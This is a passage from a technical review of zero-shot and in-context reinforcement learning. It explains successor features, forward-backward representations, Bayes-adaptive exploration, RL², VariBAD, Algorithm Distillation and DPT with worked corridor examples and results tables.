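If the reward is 1 at C, the reward vector is (0, 0, 1). Its dot product with each row gives 0 for left and 1 for right. If the reward moves to A, the vector becomes (1, 0, 0), and the same calculation gives 1 for left and 0 for right. If the reward is 0.3 at A and −2 at C, left is worth 0.3 and right is worth −2. The agent finds the better press each time without further training or exploration, provided it knows the new reward.

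This corridor is easy because the agent makes only one decision. Usually, where the agent ends up after an action also depends on its later actions, so a table of visits describes only one policy. Now take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The episode never ends, and an agent that moves towards a wall stays where it is. The agent starts in cell 3 and has stored the visits for a policy that always goes left. If every step that ends in cell 5 now earns 1, the stored table gives both actions a value of zero, because even after a first step right, that policy turns back before reaching cell 5. If the agent has also stored the visits for a policy that always goes right, it can calculate that going right is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.

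Choosing among stored policies in this way is called generalised policy improvement (GPI). The agent works out the value of each action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced generalised policy improvement. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) explains that this method guarantees, from every state, a return at least as high as that of the best stored policy.

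The GPI agent's return can be much higher than that of any stored policy. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it arrives in cell 4. From cell 3, always going right passes through cell 4 once and earns 1, and always going left earns nothing. The GPI agent keeps leaving cell 4 and stepping back in, because from either neighbouring cell one of the stored policies would go there. It earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … , or about 5.26, which is the best possible return. Two poor policies are enough here, but in general the result depends on whether the agent has stored a policy for a similar task.

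### Features in place of states

A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so it can't store a column for each. Successor features replace the states with a short list of d numbers φ(s), called features, such as the robot's speed and the height of its body. The reward has to be a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, where w is a vector of weights. The successor features of a policy are the features it can expect to accumulate:

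ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …],

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the next states. Since the weights are the same at every step, they come out of the sum, and

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)ᵀw.

An agent can learn ψ the same way it learns ordinary values, because ψ(s, a) equals the features of the next state plus γ times the successor features from there. Given a new reward, the agent finds the weights that best fit the reward in a sample of states. If one feature is forward speed, a weight of 1 rewards running forwards and a weight of −1 rewards running backwards.

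*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not exact weighted sums of the features. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that fitting the reward with the given features, then acting optimally for the fitted reward, minimises the average loss for those features if the possible rewards follow certain random distributions, such as white noise.

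GPI still has to search through its stored policies. Universal successor features avoid the search with a single network ψ(s, a, w), which predicts the successor features of the policy that is best for the weights w:

π_w(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw.

The network trains on many random values of w. At test time, the agent fits w to the new reward and feeds it to the network. This meets the strict "instant extraction" standard of Di Ventura and colleagues.

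The difficulty is choosing the features. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of n cells. One feature per cell would let the agent reach any goal, but two features are enough, cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n) for cell s. With weights cos(2πg/n) and sin(2πg/n), the reward is cos(2π(s − g)/n), which peaks at cell g and falls with distance, so the agent takes the shorter way round to g.

A natural description of the state can be a bad set of features. In a flat maze, the coordinates (x, y) give the agent's exact position, but a weighted sum ax + by is always highest at an edge, so no choice of weights can make the agent stop in the middle of a room.

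Most methods learn the features and the successor features with separate objectives, so features that suit the first objective may be poor for the second. TD-JEPA, a 2026 method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, trains both together. One network turns states into features, and another predicts the discounted sum of future features. A single loss compares this prediction with the next state's features plus γ times the prediction from that state.

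### Forward-backward representations

Another solution is to return to counting visits and let the agent learn a compressed version of the table. In continuous spaces, the successor measure plays the role of the table. It gives the expected discounted time that a policy will spend in any set of states. Dividing it by ρ, the distribution of states in the training data, gives a density m(s, a, x), and then

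Q(s, a) = E[m(s, a, x) r(x)],

where the average is over states x drawn from the data.

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) approximates this density for a whole family of policies at once. Each policy π_z has a label z, a vector of d numbers. In the paper's forward-backward (FB) representation, a forward network F describes where the agent will go from its current state, and a backward network B describes how a state can be reached. The method has four steps.

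1. Factorise the density for every policy in the family as m_z(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(x).
2. Define each policy by π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)ᵀz.
3. Train F and B on recorded transitions, without rewards, using random values of z.
4. When a reward arrives, compute z_r = E[r(x)B(x)], the average of B over the data weighted by the reward, and act with the policy π_z for z = z_r.

For a recorded step from s to s′ under action a, and another state x drawn independently from the data, the training loss in Touati and colleagues' version is

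L = E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀB(x) − γF̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)ᵀB̄(x))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)].

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which each training step treats as fixed. The last term raises the estimate for s′, the state the agent reached. The squared term makes the visits expected from s match γ times those expected from s′. Together, the two terms enforce the rule that visits to x consist of a visit on the next step, if there is one, plus the discounted visits after that. A further term fixes the scale of B, because doubling F and halving B would otherwise leave the loss unchanged.

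In the three-cell corridor, two numbers per vector are enough. Suppose half the recorded steps end at A and half at C, so dividing by ρ doubles each entry in the table of visits. One exact solution has backward vectors (1, 0) for cell A and (0, 1) for cell C. Its forward vectors are (2, 0) for left and (0, 2) for right. If the reward is 1 at C, z_r is half of (0, 1), or (0, ½). The dot product of z_r with each forward vector is 0 for left and 1 for right, the same values as before.

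Touati and Ollivier prove that if the factorisation is exact for every z, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward. For any z, the value of π_z under the reward r is E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(x)r(x)], which equals F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r. When z = z_r, this is the quantity the policy maximises when it chooses an action. Each action it chooses therefore has the highest value under its own value function, which is the condition for being optimal.

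The proof assumes that the dynamics are the ones in the training data and that z_r is an average over the same distribution ρ. It also requires an exact factorisation, which is a harder condition to meet. In a finite environment, one exists if d is larger than the number of states times the number of actions, but a continuous environment generally requires infinitely many dimensions. Touati and colleagues note that with a finite d, optimality is guaranteed only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d components of B. Successor features have much the same limitation, although FB finds its own features.

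Small errors can also lose much of the return, at least in the worst case. If the factorisation is off by ε on average from every starting point, Touati and Ollivier bound the lost return by 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the density averages 10 and no return can exceed 10. An error of 0.1, or 1% of the average density, then allows a loss of up to 3.

A compressed representation keeps long-range structure but blurs local detail. In a four-room maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped next to its goal without reaching it. Performance rose with d in all the early experiments. In Ms. Pacman, the agent saw only the screen and had to reach a goal chosen from 148 positions without being caught. The best FB agent matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals.

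The FB agent could also do tasks that the other agent had no input for specifying. To make it reach a target while avoiding certain places, Touati and Ollivier set z to B(target) minus a multiple of the sum of B over those places. Adding the vectors for two targets sent the agent to the nearer one.

### Other ways to store the answers

Di Ventura and colleagues call FB and successor features compositional because these methods compute values from a prediction of where the agent will go. Direct methods skip this prediction and train a network to output the value of an action for a given reward, so the network needs a representation of the reward as input.

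Goal-conditioned policies use the simplest task description, a target state, so they can't be given a task such as "move fast and stay upright". Hilbert representations (HILP) map each state s to a point φ(s) in a space where the distance between two points matches the number of steps between the states. A task is a direction z in that space, and the agent receives reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz for moving along it. Functional reward encoding is more general. It uses a transformer to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a code, and the policy trains on codes for goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards from random neural networks.

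Any such reward code has limited capacity, so rewards that require different behaviour can end up with the same code. How much this matters depends on whether the training rewards resemble later ones.

Proto successor measures use no rewards in training. They rely on the fact that the successor density of every policy in an environment has the form Φ(s, a, x)ᵀy + b(s, a, x), where Φ and b are the same for all policies and only the weights y differ. Given a reward function, the agent searches for the y that yields the most reward without giving any state a negative number of visits. This is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently, but the agent still has to solve it at test time.

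*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) simplifies training in another way. Its one-step version of FB learns the visits of only the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each reward. Di Ventura and colleagues report that this works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to produce an optimal policy. In the five-cell corridor, for example, an agent that has stored only the visits of "always left" learns nothing from its table about how to reach cell 5.

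### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues split a zero-shot agent's lost return into three parts. Inference error arises when the agent can't recover the best policy from what it has stored, for example because GPI has only a few policies to choose from. Reward error arises when the description of the reward is inexact. Approximation error arises when limited data and networks make the learned quantities inaccurate.

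For successor features with GPI, the bound on lost return has three terms. The first depends on the distance between the new task's weights and those of the nearest stored task, the second on how badly the features fit the reward, and the third on errors in the learned successor features, ψ. The first two are multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 when γ = 0.95, so a misfit of 0.01 in the reward could reduce the return by up to 0.4.

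They measured these errors in Four Rooms, a grid with 104 cells, four actions and no randomness, using a discount of 0.95 and 50 random seeds. The environment is small enough to calculate optimal policies and successor measures exactly, so any error comes from the representation. The features for the two successor-feature methods indicated which block of cells the agent was in. The number of features ranged from nine for 4 × 4 blocks to 104 for single cells.

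| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Grows with more features if the number of stored policies is fixed | Falls to zero as the blocks shrink | Smallest of the three methods |
| Universal successor features | None | Same as for GPI | Larger, and grows with more features |
| FB | The main error, but falls as d grows | None | Larger, and grows with d |

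The total error was similar for all three methods. The zeros in the table partly reflect how errors are classified. FB has no reward error because it never assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of given features, but if d is too small for the reward, the resulting loss counts as inference error instead.

The same thing happens when a test task is unlike the training tasks. In another test, with only four training tasks, this difference appeared as inference error for GPI and as approximation error for the other two methods. Using one network for all tasks instead of a search doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar rewards, because the network must generalise to them.

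### How close the policies come to ordinary training

Touati and colleagues carried out the first broad test of these methods, comparing FB with successor features built on ten kinds of learned features. The tests covered 13 tasks in a maze and on three simulated bodies (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped). Each agent learned from a fixed dataset that an exploring agent had collected, and most methods trained on three such datasets, with ten seeds each. For the simulated bodies, the agents used d = 50 and received the rewards of 10,000 sampled states for each new task.

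The baseline was TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained separately for each task on the same data with the rewards added. FB reached 81% of TD3's score on average, and 85% on the best dataset. The best successor features, which used Laplacian eigenfunctions, reached 74%. These eigenfunctions are smooth patterns over the state space that play the same role as the sine and cosine on the ring. The other kinds of features did well in some environments and badly in others.

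One FB agent therefore came fairly close to a set of agents each trained on one task. This is a good answer to the question in the paper's title, but it is limited because the environments were small and deterministic, and no method of this kind can perform tasks that need behaviour very different from that in the data.

Meta Motivo applies FB to a simulated humanoid, a body that is much harder to control. It is a behavioural foundation model, meaning an agent trained without task rewards to produce policies for many rewards given later. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify whether a humanoid should walk, hop or crawl, which is a reason to add examples of the desired movement. Meta Motivo's training method, FB-CPR, does this by collecting new experience as it trains and steering its value estimates by imitating recorded behaviour (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust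 Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) describes its performance as competitive. Since the agent learned partly by imitation, its success is not evidence that exploration and FB alone would be enough for such a body.

### Learning from poor data

The datasets in Touati and colleagues' test came from agents designed to explore widely. Real datasets are often small and repetitive, and Jeen found that FB performs poorly on such data. This happens because the training loss uses the value of π_z(s′), the action the policy would take next. If that action never appears in the data, nothing corrects an overestimate of its value, and the policy favours overestimated actions. In a maze task, predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, while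 actual returns were low.

Jeen's remedy, conservative FB, adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data. One version penalises the values and the other the successor measure. In a demonstration, Jeen removed every "left" action from a maze dataset and tested whether the agents could reach two goals. After a million training steps, ordinary FB reached neither goal, whereas the version with penalised values reached both. Both conservative versions also did better than FB across ExORL, a standard benchmark, and their advantage grew as the dataset shrank.

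Zheng and colleagues' results are less favourable to the penalty when data are plentiful. They compared the methods on 12 combinations of dataset and simulated body. The version with penalised values scored higher than ordinary FB in only two of the 12 with the full datasets, but in nine with 100,000 transitions from each dataset. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, but the pattern supports Jeen's view that the penalty helps most when data are scarce.

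Their own method, BREEZE, avoids evaluating missing actions by estimating the value of the next state using only actions that appear in the data. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then learns to propose actions similar to those in the data, and the agent takes the proposal with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. BREEZE also uses larger attention-based networks for F and B. The table shows the scores for Walker with the RND dataset.

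| Method | Full dataset | 100,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| FB | 661 | 264 |
| Conservative FB (penalised values) | 653 | 350 |
| BREEZE | 693 | 525 |

BREEZE scored higher than ordinary FB in all 12 combinations with full data and in 11 of 12 with little data. The full-data scores are the best each method reached at any point in training, and selecting them requires the test rewards. The diffusion model makes BREEZE slower. HILP, the direct method that uses distances, also scored higher than ordinary FB in 11 of the 12 full-data combinations, so FB's lead in the 2022 test doesn't show that factorising the successor measure is the best approach in general.

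### Which tasks to practise

These agents train without real rewards, and most practise instead on random task vectors z, usually drawn evenly from all directions. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue that this wastes most of the practice. A policy's return on task z is the dot product of z with the features that the policy accumulates. An agent's body can produce only certain combinations of features, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly at right angles to all of them. Every policy then gets about the same return, so the agent can't tell good behaviour from bad.

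The variance in return between policies, averaged over random tasks, equals the total variance of the accumulated features divided by d, the number of features. If the total stays the same, raising d from 50 to 1,000 makes this variance 20 times smaller, which may make it too small to distinguish from training noise.

Bendib and colleagues instead take their practice tasks from the data. They cut recorded trajectories into pieces, add up the discounted features along each piece, and scale the result to length 1, which gives the task vector that rewards that piece most. They then fit a smooth distribution to these vectors and draw the practice tasks from it. Across five seeds, three simulated bodies and seven ways of learning the representation, this method raised scores by 20% on average, and it improved FB on all three bodies. Scores with evenly drawn tasks often fell quickly once d passed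 100 and had almost collapsed by 750 on Cheetah and Walker, while scores with tasks from the data stayed fairly stable up to 1,000.

This qualifies Touati and Ollivier's advice to make d as large as the networks can handle, because more dimensions let the agent represent more rewards but make random practice less useful. The new method also has a bias, since it gives little practice to behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. The test tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, are ordinary movements that exploratory data are likely to contain in some form, so they probably show the method at its best.

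### Goals that are not sums of rewards

All of these methods assume that the aim is to maximise a sum of rewards, which makes the return a linear function of the visits. Some goals don't have this form, such as having the corridor agent finish half its episodes at A and half at C. If one end has the higher reward, the best policy always goes there. If the rewards are equal, every policy does equally well, and FB, which takes the action with the highest value, may go to the same end every time. No reward function makes an even split strictly better than the alternatives. Exploring evenly and matching the behaviour of an unpredictable expert have the same problem.

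Bagatella and colleagues deal with such goals using Soft FB, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward so that FB learns to produce random policies as well as deterministic ones. The direction of z still describes the task, and its length, which is at most 1, controls how random the policy is. When the length is 0, the agent chooses all actions with equal probability, and when it is near 1, the agent behaves like ordinary FB. They prove that, with exact training, for any goal that is a differentiable function of the visits, some z gives a policy arbitrarily close to the best memoryless policy.

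The proof doesn't identify that z, so the agent has to search for it, which takes it outside the strictest definition of zero-shot. In a simple test environment, Bagatella and colleagues drew 1,024 values of z, estimated the visits each would produce, and kept the best. They got the most accurate estimates from a separate generative model of the visits. Using that model, Soft FB scored 0.90 on a pure exploration task, compared with 0.37 for ordinary FB, and both scored 0.99 on tasks with ordinary rewards. On a task with a constraint, Soft FB averaged 0.65 and FB scored zero, but Soft FB's result varied greatly between the three seeds.

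The gains on larger simulated bodies depend on the measure. Entropy measures how widely the visited states and actions spread. For Walker, the entropy of states and actions together rose from 9.86 with FB to 18.01 with Soft FB, while the entropy of states alone rose only from 12.56 to 13.97. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more varied actions, and much less from visiting a wider range of states.

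## Inferring the task from recent experience

Successor features and FB can handle a new reward once someone has described it, as long as the agent's actions still have the effects they had in training. Often nobody describes the reward, or the dynamics have changed too, so the agent has to learn about the task by acting. It needs a memory and a reason to explore, because the most informative action may not be the one that looks best so far.

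### When exploring pays

Suppose an agent plays several episodes in the same three-cell corridor. It starts each episode in the middle cell, B, and the episode ends when it reaches either end, A or C. Reaching A always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 30% chance that reaching C gives a reward of 1 in every episode, and otherwise C never gives any reward. Rewards are not discounted.

In a single episode the agent should go to A, since C is worth only 0.3 on average. With N episodes to play, a first visit to C also tells the agent where to go in the rest. If C pays, the agent earns N in total. If not, it earns nothing in the first episode and 0.5 in each of the others. The average is

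0.3N + 0.7 × 0.5(N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35,

compared with 0.5N for always going to A. With two episodes, exploring earns 0.95 and going to A earns 1. With three, exploring earns 1.6 and going to A earns 1.5. The agent should therefore look at C only if it has at least three episodes left.

The Bayes-adaptive MDP turns this reasoning into an ordinary decision problem by making the agent's belief part of the state. Each new state is a pair (s, b), where s is the old state and b(c) is the probability the agent assigns to context c. The chance of reaching s′ is an average over the contexts the agent considers possible:

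P⁺(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_c b(c) P_c(s′ | s, a).

The reward is a similar average, and the belief changes by Bayes' rule after each observation. The best policy in this new MDP is called Bayes-optimal. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) stresses that this policy reduces uncertainty only insofar as doing so raises the expected return within the time available. The policy needs no separate curiosity bonus, because information is valuable only for the later rewards it leads to. The epistemic POMDP of Ghosh and colleagues applies the same idea to the uncertainty that remains after limited training.

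*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, credits this model to work by Duff in 2002. In the survey's version, only the dynamics are unknown, and the belief is a table of counts. If an action can lead to three states, the agent might start with a count of 1 for each. If it then tries the action four times and lands in the first state every time, it gives that state a probability of 5/7. Each new table of counts is a different state of the new MDP, so exact planning is feasible only in tiny problems.

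*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) points out that the policy is optimal only relative to the agent's starting belief. An agent that has two episodes left and believes C gives a reward in 30% of corridors will therefore never check C, even if the true figure is 90%.

A common shortcut is posterior sampling. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one context at random from its belief, acts as if that context were true, and then updates its belief. This requires planning in only one ordinary MDP at a time. In the corridor, the agent has a 30% chance of going to C in each episode until it has seen what is there, however many episodes remain. Over ten episodes it earns 5.82 on average, compared with 6.15 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 5 for always going to A. In a single episode it earns 0.44 on average, less than the 0.5 it would earn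 by going to A.

Zintgraf and colleagues show the same weakness on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the unexplored cells in an efficient order. An agent that uses posterior sampling picks one possible goal cell, walks straight there, and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already searched. From its second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent does as well as an agent that already knows where the goal is, while the posterior-sampling agent takes six episodes to reach that level.

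### A memory that outlasts the episode

An agent can learn to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour through practice on many tasks, which is the aim of meta-reinforcement learning. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with an ordinary recurrent network:

1. Draw a task at random and let the agent play several episodes of it, a series they call a trial.
2. At each step, give the network the current observation, its last action, the last reward and a flag that shows whether an episode has just ended. Keep the network's memory from one episode to the next, and clear it only when the trial ends.
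3. Use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust the weights so that the total reward over whole trials rises.

The third step gives the agent a reason to explore, since a poor first episode matters little if the later ones go well. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that this trade-off is implicit, because no part of the method calculates the value of information. On a new task, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. OpenAI's robot hand learned to adapt within an episode for much the same reason, and RL² extends this adaptation over several episodes.

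The first experiments showed that a network could learn to explore about as well as algorithms that experts had designed. Some used bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that give rewards with unknown probabilities. Others used random Markov decision processes (MDPs) with ten states and five actions. The table gives average total rewards on new problems.

| Problem | Random actions | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
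|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms, 10 choices | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 50 arms, 500 choices | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random MDPs, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random MDPs, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did best when time was short. Duan and colleagues suggest that it learned to stop exploring sooner than the other methods, many of which are designed to perform well in the long run. To find out why RL² fell behind on the longest bandit problem, they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, the best method on that problem. The network then performed as well as the index, so it had enough memory for the task, and its earlier shortfall came from the reinforcement learning used to train it.

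They also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes from camera images, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes of the same size, its successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. It had learned to remember where the target was, although it sometimes forgot and searched again.

### Inferring the task explicitly

A recurrent network stores its estimate of the task in the same hidden state as everything else it retains from past inputs. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) introduces PEARL, a method that keeps the task estimate separate. One network, the encoder, takes recorded transitions from the current task (state, action, reward and next state) and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector z that represents the task. A second network, the policy, receives the current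 state and one z drawn from this distribution. Both networks train on many tasks, and their weights then stay fixed.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Pre-Adaptation of Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that on a new task, PEARL draws z from a fixed starting distribution, keeps it for a whole episode, and then uses the encoder to infer a better z from what happened. This method is close to posterior sampling and is slow for the same reason.

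VariBAD, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, gives the policy the whole distribution instead of one draw from it. The policy can then act differently when it is unsure. A recurrent encoder updates the distribution after every step, using all the states, actions and rewards so far. During training, a second network called a decoder has to predict the entire trajectory from the task vector m, including the part that has not happened yet. At step t, the encoder and decoder train to maximise

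E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q_t(m) ‖ q_{t−1}(m)),

where τ is the full trajectory, q_t is the belief after t steps and the expectation is over m drawn from q_t. The first term is high when m predicts the states and rewards well. The second measures how far the belief has moved in one step, and discourages changes that do not improve the predictions. The policy trains separately to maximise reward. On a new task, VariBAD no longer needs the decoder, and only the belief changes.

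On the 5 × 5 grid, VariBAD came close to the Bayes-optimal agent. From the third episode on, it matched an agent that was told the goal. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested it on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed or walk with altered physics. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well in the third.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead adapts by changing the weights. It searches for starting weights from which a few training steps on a new task make rapid progress (*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, 2017). Zintgraf and colleagues note that such methods usually have to collect data before they adapt, so they explore first before exploiting what they found.

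### Learning from records of learning

RL² and VariBAD train by acting in many tasks. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Algorithm Distillation, which learns from saved records instead. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which reads a long sequence and predicts what comes next. Engineers call that sequence the context, hence "in-context reinforcement learning", but "history" is clearer here because "context" also refers to the hidden context that fixes the task.

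The method works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent from scratch on each of many tasks, and save everything it observes, does and earns, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones.
2. Train a transformer on stretches of these records that span several episodes. At each point, it has to predict the agent's next action from the history so far, with the loss −Σ log P(aₜ | history, oₜ), where oₜ is the current observation.
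3. On a new task, start with an empty history and let the transformer act. Add each observation, action and reward to the history, drop the oldest entries when it is full, and leave the weights fixed.

The second step works because the recorded agents improve over time. To predict the next action accurately, the transformer has to infer how good the agent has been so far and what a slightly better agent would do. When it acts on its own predictions, its behaviour improves in the same way. Laskin and colleagues tested this by training another transformer only on records of expert play, which contain no improvement. This transformer failed to learn new tasks in most of their environments.

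One of those environments, the Dark Room, has become a standard test. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid for 20 steps, knows its own position, and earns a reward only when it is on an invisible goal cell. A harder version requires the agent to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of these and came close to the best possible performance when tested on mostly new ones. It matched RL²'s final performance on the dark grids and came within 13% of it in a three-dimensional water maze with camera images.

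The transformer needed a history of two to four episodes to improve, and it did not improve at all when the history was much shorter than one episode. It also learned new tasks from less experience than the agents it had copied. Those agents had trained in large groups that pooled what they learned, so each one improved much faster relative to its own experience, and the transformer copied the progress of a single agent. Laskin and colleagues got a similar gain by keeping only every tenth episode from the record of an agent trained alone, which made the improvement from one episode to the next larger.

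### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) to predict the best action in a state, given that state and a dataset of transitions from the same task. The transitions can come from random behaviour, so DPT does not need records of an agent improving, but each training example must include the best action. On a new task, the weights stay fixed, and the transformer either receives an existing dataset or starts with an empty one and adds its own episodes.

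DPT explores even though its training doesn't reward exploration. Before it has any data about the corridor with the uncertain end C, its best prediction is that going to C is right with probability 0.3. If it samples its action from this prediction, it goes to C 30% of the time, just as posterior sampling does.

Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general, under three conditions. The transformer must fit its training distribution perfectly. The actions in the training datasets must have been chosen without privileged information about the task. Within an episode, the transformer must also take into account the actions it has already chosen, so that it acts on the same guess about the task throughout. Their experiments left out this last feature in tasks with more than one step, so for those tasks the theorem describes an idealised version of DPT. The result also means that DPT shares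 the weakness of posterior sampling, which explores at the same rate however many episodes remain.

DPT did as well on five-armed bandits as two standard exploration algorithms. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a 10 × 10 Dark Room with 20 goals left out of training. Given a dataset of random behaviour that averaged 1.1 per episode, DPT earned 61.5. If the dataset contained a visit to the goal, DPT went straight to it. It did almost as well when the actions labelled best in training came from ordinary trained agents, which is useful because the true best action is often unknown.

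DPT can do better than the algorithm that collected its training data. In one test, the rewards of all the arms depended on a few hidden features, so trying one arm revealed something about the others. The data-collecting algorithm treated each arm separately. DPT learned to use the connection and did nearly as well as a method that was given the features in advance.

### Adding estimates of value

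Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to copy actions. Rewards appear in the history, but the training loss does not depend on whether an action led to a good result. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) reports that Tarasov and colleagues recently trained the transformer with a reinforcement-learning objective instead, and that it scored about 30% higher than the original method.

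Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept Algorithm Distillation's copying but added an estimate of value. They noticed that after one unlucky episode, Algorithm Distillation often kept doing badly for several more. They labelled each step in the training records with the agent's average return at that stage of its training, and the transformer learns to predict this label along with the next action. On a new task, the transformer adds its predicted label to the history after every step, so the prediction can affect later actions.

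They compared the two methods on six types of task in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds with walls, keys and lava, using 20 new tasks of each type. The new method had a higher average return on all six, but only by 0.003 to 0.044, with both methods scoring around 0.9. On five of the six, it also had fewer drops in return of 5% or more from one episode to the next. When the task was to unlock a door, such drops occurred in 0.2% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for the other method.

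Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a reduction in noise. The return from a single episode depends partly on luck. They prove that replacing the uncertain part of the return with its expected value cannot increase the variance, provided the estimate of that value is exactly right. The proof applies to the transformer only if the transformer's internal computation resembles policy gradient, a standard method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. They call this resemblance a working interpretation, not a formal equivalence.

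The transformer may instead benefit mainly from a running estimate of how well it is doing. The labels are the same for every state an agent visited at a given stage, so they measure the agent's skill rather than how promising each state is. When the researchers replaced them with proper state values, results improved on two types of task and got worse on four. The transformer does use the estimate, because performance fell when they trained it to predict the label but kept the prediction out of the history, and when they replaced the label with a simple function of elapsed time.

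### Why learning appears in the forward pass

All these networks adapt while their weights stay fixed, so any learning must happen in the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. This is not very surprising for networks trained on records of learning. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a general framework for such training, with DPT as a special case. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it bounds how far the trained network can depart from the algorithm it copies and shows that transformers can approximate several well-known algorithms. Wang and colleagues object that the weights in these constructions are very complicated and that no evidence shows training would find them.

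It is harder to explain why learning appears in networks such as RL², which are trained only to earn reward or predict value. The clearest results concern temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way to estimate how much reward a given policy will earn from each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, TD moves its estimate v(s) towards r + γv(s′). *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained transformers to predict values in many random tasks and found that they carried out TD internally, with each layer performing one round of updates on the data in the history.

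Wang and colleagues analyse this computation for histories that list every state with its reward and the probabilities of the next states. Each layer then replaces the estimate v(s) with r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s)v(s′). They prove that the estimate approaches the true value in every such task as the number of layers grows. For example, if a state leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 at every step, and γ is 0.9, its true value is 10. The estimate is 1 after one layer, 1.9 after two, 2.71 after three and 9.58 after thirty.

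They also prove that the weights that carry out TD are a global minimum of the training loss, again in the limit of infinitely many layers. The loss is the size of the average change that training would make to the weights. At the minimum that change is zero, so training that reached these weights would tend to stay there. The proof does not show that training will reach them, or that they are the only weights with this property. It also assumes a simplified transformer whose layers all share the same weights and whose attention is linear.

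Their experiments suggest that training does reach the TD solution, at least in small problems. They trained 30-layer networks on 20,000 random tasks, and the weights averaged over 20 runs matched that solution apart from some noise. The same happened when they trained the networks to predict observed returns, a method that does not involve TD, so the result was not simply a copy of the training algorithm. In the 2024 work, TD also emerged in ordinary transformers without these simplifications, although the proofs do not cover that case.

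These results are about predicting the value of a fixed policy, but an agent also has to choose actions and explore. Moeini and colleagues describe a proof by Park and colleagues that comes closer to this. It concerns a one-layer network trained to minimise regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. With the best weights, the network carries out a known algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Nobody has a comparable proof for a realistic agent such as RL² or VariBAD.

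### Recognising a task or learning it

These experiments leave open whether the networks learn anything new. Moeini and colleagues raise the possibility that the early networks only identified which training task the current one resembled, and then acted as if it were that task. Such a network would also improve as its history grew, because more evidence makes the task easier to identify, so improvement on a new task is not enough to show that a network is learning.

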